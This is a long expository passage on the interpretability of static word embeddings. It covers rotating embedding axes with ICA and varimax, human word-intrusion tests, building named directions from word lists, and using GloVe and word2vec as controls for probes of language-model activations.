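Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, used SVD to rotate Russian word vectors. Many of the first axes, those with the most variance, were readable. They corresponded to surnames, foreign words, parts of speech, fairy-tale characters and, in one case, Wikipedia discussion pages. In a model trained on Russian books, the words at one end of an early axis included the Russian for *whispered*, *glanced back* and *cried out*.

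Zobnin also trained fastText twice on the Russian Wikipedia, which comes close to the two-run test suggested earlier for GloVe. He took the 50 highest and 50 lowest words for each coordinate, then paired the coordinates across runs whose lists overlapped most. Even after this matching, the unrotated coordinates had little in common, as expected if their orientation is random. After the SVD rotation, the earlier axes matched well and came out in nearly the same order. The later ones did not, because their variances are almost equal and so SVD only weakly determines their directions.

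The paper contains a proof that seems to contradict Park and colleagues. Zobnin measures the readability of coordinate $k$ by

$$I_k=\sum_{i,j}W_{ik}W_{jk}\,(W_i\cdot W_j)$$

where $W_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and $W_{ik}$ its value on coordinate $k$. This is high if similar words have similar values. Adding up over all coordinates turns $\sum_k W_{ik}W_{jk}$ into the dot product $W_i\cdot W_j$, so the total is $\sum_{i,j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$, which no rotation can change. On this measure, rotation can make some coordinates more readable only at the expense of others.

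The proof is correct, but the measure mostly rewards variance. For *king*, *queen*, *bread* and *cheese*, the royalty and food coordinates score 3.34 each. On the rotated axes, the contrast between royalty and food scores 2.69, and the coordinate on which all four words have the value 0.71 scores 4.00. The totals agree, as they must, but the highest score goes to the one coordinate that doesn't distinguish the words. The distance ratio uses only the top few words on each coordinate, and a rotation can improve those lists on many coordinates at once.

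### How independent components fix the axes

SVD chooses axes by variance, so it cannot choose between directions with equal variance. Independent component analysis (ICA) first subtracts the mean and rescales the vectors so that they have the same variance in every direction, a step called whitening. It then chooses a rotation by the shape of the distribution along each axis.

Adding up many independent quantities gives a normal distribution (a bell curve), so an axis that mixes many features should look nearly normal, while one that follows a single feature should not. One measure of the difference is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for distributions with a few extreme values.

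Suppose 5 per cent of words have some property, and a coordinate is 1 for those words and 0 for all others. The coordinate's kurtosis is 18. An axis that mixes two such properties equally has a kurtosis of 10.5 if the properties are independent, and one that mixes 300 has a kurtosis of 3.05, close to the normal distribution's 3. ICA can undo the mixing without information about what the properties are, by rotating the axes until the distributions along them are as far from normal as possible.

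This also answers an old objection to factor rotation. Charles Spearman and many later statisticians distrusted rotated factors because every rotation fits the data equally well, as Rohe and Zeng (2020) recount in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. That is true if the factors are normally distributed, since rotating independent normal values with equal variance doesn't change their joint distribution. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, the normal is the only distribution of independent values with this property. If independent factors have any other distribution, the data contain evidence of the right axes. Rohe and Zeng prove that a factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3, and that varimax can recover independent factors of this kind. When they analysed 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the data formed streaks running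 out from the centre, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes.

The argument depends on the data having such streaks, so *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) first tests statistically for structure that depends on rotation, then uses varimax to find the axes. Its vectors come from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space.

### What judges found on independent components

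Musil and Mareček ran the human test that Park and colleagues left out. Their judges scored 31 per cent on word2vec and 42 per cent on ICA. Corrected for guessing, this means that about 14 per cent of the ends of word2vec coordinates were readable, compared with 27 per cent for ICA. All three judges found the intruder in 19 per cent of the ICA questions, about twice as often as for word2vec, and they agreed on a wrong word less often with ICA.

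GPT-4 found 27 per cent of the intruders for word2vec and 51 per cent for ICA. GPT-3.5 also judged the axes of principal component analysis (PCA), which is SVD after subtracting the mean, and found 27 per cent of the intruders, slightly fewer than for the original coordinates. Musil and Mareček suggest that PCA puts as much information as possible into the first components and leaves most of the others as noise. This fits Zobnin's finding that only the early axes are stable.

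ICA changes some cosines because it includes whitening, which is not a rotation. But a word's value on an ICA coordinate is still its position along a straight line through the original word2vec space, up to a constant shift, and the intrusion test uses only the order of the words along that line. The judges were therefore evaluating directions already present in the word2vec vectors, though these directions need not be at right angles to each other.

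Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, removed the effect of whitening from the comparison. They trained skip-gram vectors with 300 coordinates on a 17-million-word text, whitened them, and compared four sets of axes that differ only by a rotation. One set, ZCA, stays as close as possible to the original axes. They also tested the vectors after setting all but the ten largest values in absolute value for each word to zero.

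| Axes | Distance ratio | Analogies with ten values (%) | Similarity with ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 | 10 | 0.17 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 13 | 0.20 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 18 | 0.27 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 37 | 0.36 |

With all 300 values, every row would show 54 per cent on analogies and a correlation of 0.45 with human similarity ratings. The information is the same, but ICA concentrates more of it in a few coordinates per word. This result matters because it does not depend on the distance ratio. After ICA, *ferrari* has large values on a coordinate for cars and another for Italian things, and *kurosawa* has large values on one for film and another for Japanese things. Musil and Mareček combined coordinates in a similar way by multiplying two of them. The words with the highest product of a sound coordinate and an animal coordinate were *growl*, *barking* and *purr*.

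Varimax and ICA are more similar than the gap between their results suggests. After whitening, minimising the Crawford–Ferguson formula amounts to maximising the sum of all fourth powers, whatever the value of $\kappa$, which is the same as maximising kurtosis. Yamagiwa and colleagues' version of ICA uses $\log\cosh x$ instead. For a value of 10, the fourth power is 10,000 but $\log\cosh$ is only about 9.3. Perhaps varimax does worse because a few extreme words can determine the directions of its axes.

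A method that searches for unusual directions will find some even in random data, especially when there are few words for each coordinate. Yamagiwa and colleagues think it unlikely that chance explains the directions they found in other languages, where they had 50,000 words for 300 coordinates. Finding the same axes again from different data would be better evidence.

### Do the same components come back?

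Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, then used a dictionary to match the axes. Many axes had a clear counterpart in every language, including those for first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals. The axes from PCA matched much less well.

As a harder test, they used the matched axes to translate words from English into five other European languages. The correct translation came first 19 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for principal axes and 85 per cent for a rotation fitted to a dictionary. They describe ICA as comparable to the dictionary-based methods, but on these vectors it was comparable only to the fitted rotation, and only after they had randomly distorted each language's space. The shared axes seem real, but they cover only part of what the languages have in common.

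Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, tested how many components recur across runs. ICA starts from random values, so they ran it ten times on each of three sets of 300-coordinate fastText vectors and grouped similar components. By their threshold, 118 groups were highly reproducible in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. Only 26 groups matched across all three languages. Five people who knew the languages then judged whether matched axes were similar in meaning, with a kappa of 0.364. Li and colleagues read this as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement, but kappa measures how far the judges agreed with one another, so it doesn't show how many of the matches they accepted.

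ICA does not guarantee readable labels on newer models either. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, applied it to 25 models that turn whole texts into vectors. For paired texts, such as a question and its answer, they looked for the component on which the two halves differed most, and labeled it by listing the common words with the highest and lowest values. For English sentences and their Finnish translations, one model's list included Finnish words for translating into Finnish. For school science questions, another model's list had *rope*, *worm* and *needle* at the answer end and *education* and *opinions* at the other.

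But the quality of the labels depended heavily on the model and the dataset. For news summaries and pairs of contradictory statements, the words formed no clear category. Those two datasets had only 80 and 90 pairs, while the others had between 937 and 5,000. With so few texts for 32 components, ICA may have picked up chance patterns in the sample, so the failure may be due more to the amount of data than to the method.

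### How much of the gap lies in the axes

Rotation adds no information to a set of vectors. So when the top words become more coherent after a rotation, as they did for both skip-gram and GloVe, the original axes must have caused at least part of the difficulty in reading the vectors. The evidence from human judges is for word2vec. *SCDTour* (2025) uses ICA axes of GloVe vectors to explain how words change meaning, but neither Park and colleagues nor Musil and Mareček asked people to judge rotated GloVe coordinates.

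The gain from the best rotation found so far is a lower bound on how much the choice of axes matters. ICA and varimax search iteratively, and they optimise a statistical property that only tends to go with meaning, so more readable axes may exist. Yamagiwa and colleagues' search converged slowly, with a distance ratio of 1.42 after 100 iterations and 1.55 after 10,000.

Rotation can also make only a limited number of features readable, because it cannot add axes. In Musil and Mareček's test, the human scores imply about 140 readable ends among the 512 word2vec coordinates and about 280 after ICA. By the same correction for guessing, SPINE produced nearly 700 readable coordinates from 300-coordinate word2vec vectors. The judges, vocabularies and questions differed, and several SPINE coordinates may share a theme. Still, if the vectors hold more features than axes, we would expect SPINE to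 produce more readable coordinates than ICA, because SPINE can add axes.

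## What named directions and probes recover from the same vectors

Rotation and sparse coding find directions that people name afterwards, but researchers can also start with the name. To test whether GloVe contains information about size, they can build a size direction from the vectors of a few words and check whether other words fall along it in the right order. This requires no new axes or retraining, so it tests what the original vectors contain even if nobody can read their coordinates.

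### Directions from opposites

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, built directions from words with opposite meanings. For size, they took $A$ = {*large, big, huge*} and $B$ = {*small, little, tiny*} and averaged the nine possible differences:

$$d_{\text{size}}=\frac19\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}(v_a-v_b)$$

The size score of *horse* is the dot product of its vector with $d_{\text{size}}$, a weighted sum of all 300 coordinates.

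Subtracting the vectors of two opposite words removes what they have in common. Suppose the vector of *big* is $m+s$ and that of *small* is $m-s$, where $m$ reflects that both are common adjectives and $s$ reflects size. Their difference is $2s$. If $m$ is much longer than $s$, projecting words onto the vector of *big* alone ranks them mostly by their component along $m$, which has little to do with size.

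To test the method, Grand and colleagues used 300-coordinate GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion tokens of web text. They chose 52 category-feature pairs, such as animals by size or sports by danger, and asked 25 people per pair to rate the items on a sliding scale. The median correlation between the GloVe scores and the average ratings was 0.47, and the correlation was statistically significant for 32 of the 52 pairs. When they computed the GloVe scores from only one end of each scale, the median fell to 0.06.

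Results varied widely. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender but −0.15 for cities by cost. Disagreement between raters explains little of this variation, because the average ratings from one half of the raters typically correlated at 0.94 with those from the other half. A few extreme items, such as whales and mice, don't explain the successes. Among the 32 significant cases, the median correlation was 0.61, and it was still 0.47 after Grand and colleagues removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings.

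The method chooses the direction without using the ratings, so a correlation of 0.47 is stronger evidence than it would be for a coordinate selected to match them. If someone picked whichever of 300 meaningless coordinates best matched the ratings of 34 animals, its correlation would typically be about 0.5 by chance.

The direction is less sharply defined than the word "scale" suggests. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that each of the nine differences had an average cosine of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight. Much of that agreement arises because each difference shares a word with four of the others. Six word vectors of equal length, all equally similar to one another, would give 0.43 for this reason alone. The ratings are therefore much better evidence than the cosines that these directions capture something.

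### Directions from lists of words

Many concepts, such as metals or cooking, have no opposite. Şenel and colleagues instead built directions from the 110 word lists in SEMCAT, the collection behind their readability score. The simplest way is to average the vectors of the words on a list. Their own method gives each coordinate a weight that depends on how differently the listed words and the rest of the vocabulary are distributed along it. If the listed words have mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ on a coordinate, and all other words have $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q$, the weight is the Bhattacharyya distance between two normal distributions:

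$$\frac14\ln\!\left[\frac14\left(\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_q^2}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2}+2\right)\right]+\frac14\,\frac{(\mu_p-\mu_q)^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2}$$

The first term is large when the listed words are unusually tightly or loosely grouped, and the second is large when their average is unusual. On coordinate 133 of Şenel and colleagues' GloVe vectors, the averages are close, at −0.08 for car words and −0.04 for the whole vocabulary. The standard deviations differ more, at 0.15 for car words and 0.35 for the vocabulary, so the weight is about 0.16, nearly all of it from the first term. The largest weight for any list and coordinate is 0.63. Şenel and colleagues then rescale the weights, give each one the sign of $\mu_p-\mu_q$, and multiply them by the standardised word vectors. This produces 110 new named coordinates.

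The weights also show that coordinate 2 of the original GloVe vectors mainly separates words for sciences, while coordinate 6 is weakly related to many categories. A few coordinates carry most of the weight for mathematics, but the weight for animals and tools is spread over many. Of the 300 coordinates, 255 passed a test for a normal distribution, although a test on 50,000 words should detect even small departures. Coordinates that mix many features should look normally distributed, according to the argument behind independent component analysis.

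Şenel and colleagues trained GloVe a second time from new starting values and describe the category results as nearly identical, apart from the order of the coordinates. This comes close to the two-run test of whether GloVe's axes recur, but they compared only the number of peaks and the total weight of each category. Two randomly oriented sets of axes could well agree on both, so the comparison doesn't show whether the axes recur.

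On the SEMCAT score, the new coordinates reach 71.3 and those from simple averages 51.5, compared with 12.0 for GloVe. The first two scores are partly circular because the same word lists were used to build and score the coordinates. In a fairer test, Şenel and colleagues built each direction from 60 per cent of a category's list and checked whether the other 40 per cent ranked near the top. The distance-based weights again did better than the averages, even with only the 25 largest weights kept per category.

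### Human ratings from a linear map

Binder and colleagues used a larger set of named properties in a 2016 study. They collected ratings from 0 to 6 for 535 English words on 65 attributes with known counterparts in the brain, such as *Taste*, *Motion* and *Fearful*. For example, *coffee* has high ratings for *Taste* and *Smell*, and *dog* has a high rating for *Sound*.

Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, tested how well word vectors predict these ratings. The linear version fits a matrix $M$ such that $B\approx WM$, where the rows of $W$ are the word vectors and the rows of $B$ are their ratings. Each column of $M$ is a direction for one attribute. Utsumi fitted $M$ to 534 of the 535 words, predicted the ratings of the remaining word, and repeated this for every word.

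On a 560-million-word collection of American English, the average rank correlation over the 65 attributes was 0.60 for skip-gram and 0.49 for GloVe. Replacing the matrix with a small neural network raised these to 0.63 and 0.55. Predictions were best for attributes related to causes, thinking, social life and attention, where the correlations generally exceeded 0.7 for skip-gram with the network. They were worse for most bodily sensations, space and time, though *Vision*, *Shape* and *Texture* were predicted well. The ratings measure how much an attribute matters to a word, so a high value for *Color* doesn't indicate which colour.

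Good predictions don't always mean that the vectors contain the property. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, ran the same kind of mapping on the input vectors of the language model BERT and got a correlation of 0.74 with the Binder ratings. When they replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the attribute's name (2 for *dog* and *Taste*), the correlation was still 0.71.

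One likely reason is that some attributes get higher values than others for almost every word. If the correlation compares the order of the attributes within each word, a model can score well by predicting the same order every time. Utsumi's figures are less exposed to this problem because they compare words on one attribute at a time. Herasimchyk and colleagues also checked whether the predicted ratings gave each word the right nearest neighbours. This test separated the two cases better, with scores of 0.56 for the real ratings and 0.30 for the letter counts.

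They conclude that such mappings recover similarities between words, not individual properties. That seems too strong as a general rule, since Grand and colleagues recovered orderings within a single category, such as animals by size. But it is a reasonable concern about the Binder data. When Utsumi left out one animal, the other animals stayed in the training set, so the map could do well by giving the missing word typical animal ratings based on its similarity to them.

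Researchers have used such maps to extend the ratings to many new words, according to *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (2020). The maps can also show how a word's meaning has changed. In *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) mapped word vectors from the 1910s and the 2000s to the Binder attributes and compared the results. *Plane* rose on *Motion*, *Audition* and *Path* as it came to mean an aircraft. *Terrific* rose on *Pleasant* and *Happy* and fell on *Harm* and *Fearful*.

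Oda and colleagues used BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so their results are not evidence about static embeddings, but they do show that named directions can be practical. On a standard set of 37 words, distances between the mapped vectors predicted the amount of change about as well as distances between the original vectors (rank correlations of 0.667 and 0.645, respectively).

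### Tying GloVe's coordinates to a thesaurus

The methods above leave GloVe's own coordinates unreadable. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, changed the training so that each coordinate stands for a chosen concept. They took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, one per coordinate, and added a penalty to GloVe's objective $J$:

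$$J+k\sum_{i,j}f(X_{ij})\Big[\sum_{l:\,i\in F_l}g(w_{i,l})+\sum_{l:\,j\in F_l}g(\tilde w_{j,l})\Big]$$

Here $F_l$ is the group assigned to coordinate $l$, $w_{i,l}$ is the value of word $i$ on that coordinate, and $k=0.1$ sets the weight of the penalty. The function $g$ falls as its input rises, from 3.7 at −1 to 0.5 at 0 and 0.09 at 1. Training therefore pushes *battle* towards a high value on the warfare coordinate. Rotating the vectors would change the penalty, so the new objective, unlike the original, has a privileged basis.

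The penalty acts directly on about 33,000 of the 90 million numbers in the word vectors. It affects other words indirectly, because the first term still places words with similar contexts close together. For example, *insurgency* and *mujahideen* rank high on the warfare coordinate although neither is in the thesaurus group. The same process can also rank unrelated words high. The coordinate for taste has *polish* at the top and also ranks *kraków* and *warsaw* high, because the training text was all in lower case, which made *polish* and *Polish* the same word.

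Five people took an intrusion test with one question for each of the 300 original and 300 modified coordinates, in random order. On average, they found 28 per cent of the intruders for the original GloVe and 71 per cent for the modified version. After a correction for guessing, these scores imply that about 10 per cent of the original coordinates and 63 per cent of the modified ones were readable. The original's score is close to the 23 per cent that GloVe got in the SPINE study, which used different vectors and judges.

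Making the vectors easier to read did little harm to their performance. The modified vectors solved 71.2 per cent of analogies, compared with 71.0 for the originals, and agreed slightly better with human similarity ratings (0.579, compared with 0.552). They also classified film reviews more accurately, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the original vectors' accuracy as 72.6 per cent in one table and 77.3 in another.

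In the same study, Şenel and colleagues also tested GloVe vectors without retraining. They averaged the vectors in each thesaurus group and used each word's dot products with the 300 averages as its new coordinates. These coordinates reached 65.0 on a variant of the SEMCAT score, compared with 65.2 for the modified training and 29.2 for the original GloVe coordinates. By this measure, the ordinary vectors therefore already captured the concepts about as well as the retrained ones.

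Replacing the vectors with these dot products lowered accuracy on semantic analogies from 78.9 to 12.4 per cent. But the 300 averages are very likely linearly independent, in which case the replacement is reversible and loses no information. It only changes the cosines, as stretching the axes does. Someone who wants to read the vectors can use the dot products for labels and keep the originals for comparing words. Retraining is useful mainly when one set of vectors has to do both.

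### Finding a concept that someone put in

People chose the concepts, listed their words and assigned the coordinates, so the high score of the modified coordinates doesn't mean that GloVe's training alone produced coordinates for warfare or taste. The intrusion questions also used the top-ranked words, many of which come from the lists, so the judges were partly testing how well Roget's Thesaurus groups words.

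A named direction can still reveal something if the result could have been different. Roget's editors did not put *insurgency* in the warfare group, so its high rank reflects how people use the word. Grand and colleagues chose the words that defined cost, but the vectors did not rank cities by it. In both cases a person chose the concept, and the text determined where the other words fell.

A direction needs testing on words that were not used to build it. With 300 coordinates, a linear model can fit any values to 300 words whose vectors are linearly independent, so it could fit a list of random words as perfectly as a list of metals. Only the direction fitted to metals should also pick out metals that were not on the list.

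Named directions cannot reveal a theme nobody thought to look for, such as the famous people called David that independent component analysis found. But unsupervised methods like this one can miss a property as ordinary as size if it doesn't stand out statistically.

### Static vectors as a control for language models

A probe is a model, usually linear, trained to predict a known property from a vector. Utsumi's matrix amounts to 65 probes. Researchers often apply probes to activations, the internal vectors that a large language model computes as it processes text. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes that predicted, from Llama-2's activations, where places are and when historical figures died. They described such representations of place and time as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

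GloVe and word2vec are baselines for judging what can be concluded from a successful probe. Their vectors come from word co-occurrence, and no network processes a name before the probe is applied to its vector. If a probe can predict a city's latitude from its GloVe vector, then predicting it from Llama-2's activations does not by itself show that the model has learned more than associations between words.

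Barenholtz repeated four published analyses with static vectors in place of activations. For places and dates, he used Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, with the same training and test split. He represented a name with several words by the average of its words' vectors. Accuracy is given as $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

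| Source of the prediction | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| True country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The static vectors account for about half the variance, though neither training method uses a map or a calendar. Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names changes with location. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, while names of western places are closer to *ucla* and *purdue*. Together, these similarities narrow down a place's longitude.

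The last row comes from a rule that assigns each item the average for its true country or century. It beats both language models, so a high $R^2$ requires little more than sorting items into the right groups. Within countries, the predictions from GloVe and Llama-2 order places poorly, with latitude correlations of 0.06 and 0.35.

Averaging the words in a name also mixes up places and people that share those words. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. On the items it covers, it reached an $R^2$ of 0.79 for both geographic coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, while Llama-2 reached 0.89 and 0.90 for the coordinates and 0.82 for year of death. Wikipedia2Vec's $R^2$ for places is about the same as Pythia's, but its median error is 2,448 kilometres, compared with 1,192 for Pythia and 758 for Llama-2.

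The other two cases concern inner states. One set of sentences describes painful situations, with matched controls describing states such as fear or sadness. With averaged static vectors, including those of fastText, a randomly chosen pain sentence scored higher than a control 85 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for 25 language models. Static vectors did worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, at 66 to 71 per cent.

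For emotions, the original stories were not available, so Barenholtz used stories that another model had written from the same instructions, which forbade naming the emotion. Static vectors identified the correct emotion out of 12 in 41 to 51 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for uniform guessing. The stories evidently still contained vocabulary associated with each emotion, even without its name.

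### The case for richer models

Those who see probes as evidence of richer models can cite several of Barenholtz's own results. Llama-2's input vectors predict location about as well as GloVe does, even when averaged over all parts of a name, so most of the improvement to 0.88 comes from processing inside the network. Llama-2 also has to infer which place or person a name refers to, whereas Wikipedia2Vec is given that information.

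Differences in location within countries provide better evidence. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear model could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what remained. Within countries, the probe's predictions had correlations of 0.55 with latitude and 0.53 with longitude. After he also removed what static vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Most of this local ordering therefore can't be linearly predicted from the static vectors.

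Probes had mixed results on groups left out of their training data. When Barenholtz held out whole periods of history, $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama-2 but −0.11 for GloVe and −0.16 for word2vec. When he held out whole continents, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vectors contain an accurate world map that a linear probe can read.

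Experiments that change a model's activations and observe its behaviour provide a different kind of evidence. Barenholtz cites studies in which adding an emotion or pain direction changed a language model's behaviour. Static vectors have no behaviour to compare, so they cannot serve as a control for these experiments.

A more basic objection to contrasting word associations with world models is that place names appear with different words partly because the places are in different parts of the world. A system that learns those associations well enough might form something like a map, so rough geography in GloVe could mean that GloVe has a crude one. Barenholtz argues only that a successful probe cannot by itself distinguish word associations from a world model, not that language models lack world models. He recommends that researchers run the same probe on static vectors and report both the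 size of the language model's advantage and whether that advantage goes beyond finer sorting of the same kind.

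## What beating GloVe or word2vec does and does not establish

Papers that propose more readable word vectors usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The new coordinates score higher on a readability test than those of GloVe or word2vec.
2. A higher score means that people understand the coordinates better.
3. The published GloVe and word2vec coordinates fairly represent what dense vectors have to offer.
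4. The property the method was designed around, usually sparsity, caused the higher score.

The conclusion is that the method makes word representations interpretable. Subramanian and colleagues, for example, call SPINE's intrusion scores their key result and say this result strengthens the case that sparsity and non-negativity produce coherent coordinates. The first premise is well supported, since sparse vectors scored higher than dense ones in every human test that compared them, but the other three are weaker.

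### What a higher score measures

The intrusion test uses human judges, but it checks only a few of a coordinate's words. SPINE's penalties allow a coordinate to be fully on for about 2,250 of the 15,000 words SPINE was trained on, and judges see four of them. If those four are *theorem, mathematical, mathematician* and *equations*, a judge will find the intruder even if the coordinate's other words have nothing to do with mathematics.

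Someone who understands a coordinate should also be able to predict its values for new words. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on language model features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. One language model described a feature after reading up to 15 texts that activate it strongly. Another then used the description to sort 100 texts, half of which activated the feature at varying strengths and half of which did not. In a similar test for word vectors, people could name a coordinate from its top words, then guess which of two lower-ranked words has the higher value.

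Scores can also rise because judges have more information. *Word Equations* reports a significant lead over ordinary sparse coding ($p=0.00055$) when judges saw a label for each of its own method's coordinates. The sparse-coding coordinates had no labels. If labels are part of the method, this is a fair test of the whole method, but it is weaker evidence that the top words themselves are more coherent.

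The second premise is weakest when researchers replace human judges with a calculation. Xia and Zhu conclude from the distance ratio alone that their vectors are more interpretable, but meaningless sparse vectors can also score well on it.

### A reference close to guessing

In the SPINE study, judges found 23 per cent of the intruders on GloVe's coordinates, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. With 300 questions per method, a competitor needs to score only about 30 per cent to beat GloVe by a statistically significant margin. After correction for guessing, that score means that one coordinate in eight is readable, so a method can beat GloVe even if most of its coordinates are unreadable.

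A control experiment by Şenel and colleagues shows that GloVe's axes are easy to beat. They picked 300 words at random and used every word's dot products with those 300 as its new coordinates. Averaged over ten draws, this raised GloVe's score on their category test from 29.2 to 47.6. The procedure uses no sparsity, tuning or new training. It presumably works because each new axis points towards a word. If that word is *cheese*, the words with the highest values on that axis will tend to be related to cheese, whereas GloVe's own axes don't point towards any particular word.

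The resulting vectors are poor for most other purposes. Their average correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.115, compared with 0.552 for the original GloVe vectors. But they would have looked like a large improvement in a study that measured only readability.

Carrington and colleagues raise a similar concern about accuracy. One embedding may seem better than another on word tasks largely because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. One of their remedies is to pick the solution that does best on the task. For readability, that would mean comparing each new method with GloVe or word2vec after the best available rotation. This is a harder test, since judges found 31 per cent of the intruders on word2vec's own axes and 42 per cent after independent component analysis (ICA).

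Comparisons with the published axes are still useful in practice, because people download these files, and anyone who wants to read single coordinates will probably do better with SPINE's version. But the comparisons test only one arbitrary set of axes, so they can't show that dense vectors are unreadable in general.

### What changes along with sparsity

The fourth premise is about cause, and sparse vectors differ from their dense baselines in many ways besides sparsity.

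| Difference | Dense baseline | Sparse version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of coordinates | usually 300 | 1,000 for SPINE, up to 3,000 for SPOWV |
| Coordinates tested | all 300, or the 25 with most variance | a random 300, or the 25 with most variance |
| Words used to fit the coordinates | 400,000 (GloVe) or 3 million (word2vec) | 15,000 for SPINE |
| Sign | positive and negative | often no negative values |
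| Tuning for readability | none | by topic coherence for SPINE |

Adding coordinates can raise or lower the score. SPINE's coordinates became more coherent as their number grew, but when Şenel and colleagues trained GloVe at different sizes, its category score fell from 29.6 with 200 coordinates to 26.9 with 400, and the score of their thesaurus-based version fell from 69.9 to 61.8. So when two methods have different numbers of coordinates, it is hard to tell which one the difference favours.

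The vocabulary matters too. Şenel and colleagues ran SPINE with its recommended settings on GloVe vectors for 288,000 words. The resulting vectors had an average correlation of 0.207 with human similarity ratings and solved 13 per cent of analogies, compared with 0.552 and 71 per cent for the original vectors. SPOWV codes of the same vectors did much better, at 0.538 and 55 per cent. In each study, the method that did worse used settings that someone else had tuned for a different situation. SPINE might have done better here with new settings, as might SPOWV in the SPINE study with settings suited to 1,000 coordinates.

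The sign of the coordinates is a smaller problem. The usual test misses themes at the negative end of a dense coordinate, but this is easy to fix. Before combining ICA coordinates, Musil and Mareček found the words for which each coordinate was the strongest, and flipped the coordinate's sign if its average over those words was negative.

The SPINE study contains evidence that sparsity is not enough. As Subramanian and colleagues describe them, the SPOWV codes were also sparse and non-negative. They had the same number of coordinates as SPINE and came from the same GloVe and word2vec files. Yet SPINE scored 40 points higher than SPOWV when both started from GloVe and 33 points higher with word2vec. SPOWV led the dense vectors by only 5 and 16 points, so most of SPINE's lead over the dense vectors was also a lead over another sparse method.

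Subramanian and colleagues attribute SPINE's success to the neural network, which can apply non-linear transformations, but tuning is at least as plausible an explanation. They tuned SPINE for topic coherence, whereas, as they point out, SPOWV's settings were chosen for word similarity. They also tried SPINE without the penalty on intermediate values. At a similar reconstruction error, the penalty made the codes 22 per cent sparser for GloVe and 67 per cent sparser for word2vec. Subramanian and colleagues would have had to show both versions to judges to find out whether the penalty also makes the codes more readable.

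Sparsity is not necessary for readable coordinates either. The GloVe vectors that Şenel and colleagues tied to a thesaurus are dense, and people found 71 per cent of the intruders in word intrusion tests on them. Rotation also makes coordinates easier to read without setting any values to zero. ICA and factor rotation do seem to use sparse structure, since they look for axes on which a few words have large values and most are near zero. But this suggests that the structure is already in the dense vectors and that a sparsity penalty is one of several ways to find it.

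The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from comparing vectors with the same number of coordinates, so that extra coordinates can't explain the results. In these comparisons, Murphy and colleagues' sparse vectors were far more readable than SVD vectors, and Luo and colleagues got a similar gain from non-negativity alone. But neither study rotated its dense vectors first, so part of the gain may come from better axes.

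### A fairer comparison

A better experiment would start from one set of trained vectors and a fixed vocabulary. Every version would get the same amount of tuning, based on a different score from the one used in the final test. Judges would see questions about all versions in random order, without knowing which version each question was about. Each row of the table pairs two versions that differ as little as possible.

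| Version | Compared with | What the difference isolates | Closest published comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published axes | Random rotations | Anything that training left in the axes | Yamagiwa and colleagues applied random transformations, but only in a translation test |
| ICA or factor rotation | Random rotations | The choice of axes | Park and colleagues, Yamagiwa and colleagues, and Musil and Mareček, with non-random reference axes |
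| Sparse code with 300 coordinates | Best rotation | Sparsity and non-negativity | Murphy and colleagues, with SVD axes |
| Sparse code with 1,000 or more | Sparse code with 300 | Extra coordinates | Murphy and colleagues |
| Trained vectors | Untrained vectors given the same treatment | What the trained vectors contribute | Şenel and colleagues, with random vectors |

The comparison in the first row needs the most data, because the difference is probably small. An experimenter needs about 1,400 questions per version to reliably distinguish a score of 30 per cent from one of 35. One set of 300 axes can't supply that many independent questions, but several random rotations of the same vectors would provide more for the rotated version. Word2vec should show no difference, but a difference for GloVe would be interesting because its optimiser treats coordinates separately.

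Untrained vectors matter most as a baseline for automatic scores, which can be high for random vectors simply because the vectors are sparse. When people look for the intruder instead, they should find it about 20 per cent of the time, because the top words on a coordinate of random vectors are random words. A higher score would mean that the questions contain clues, such as an intruder that is rarer than the other words.

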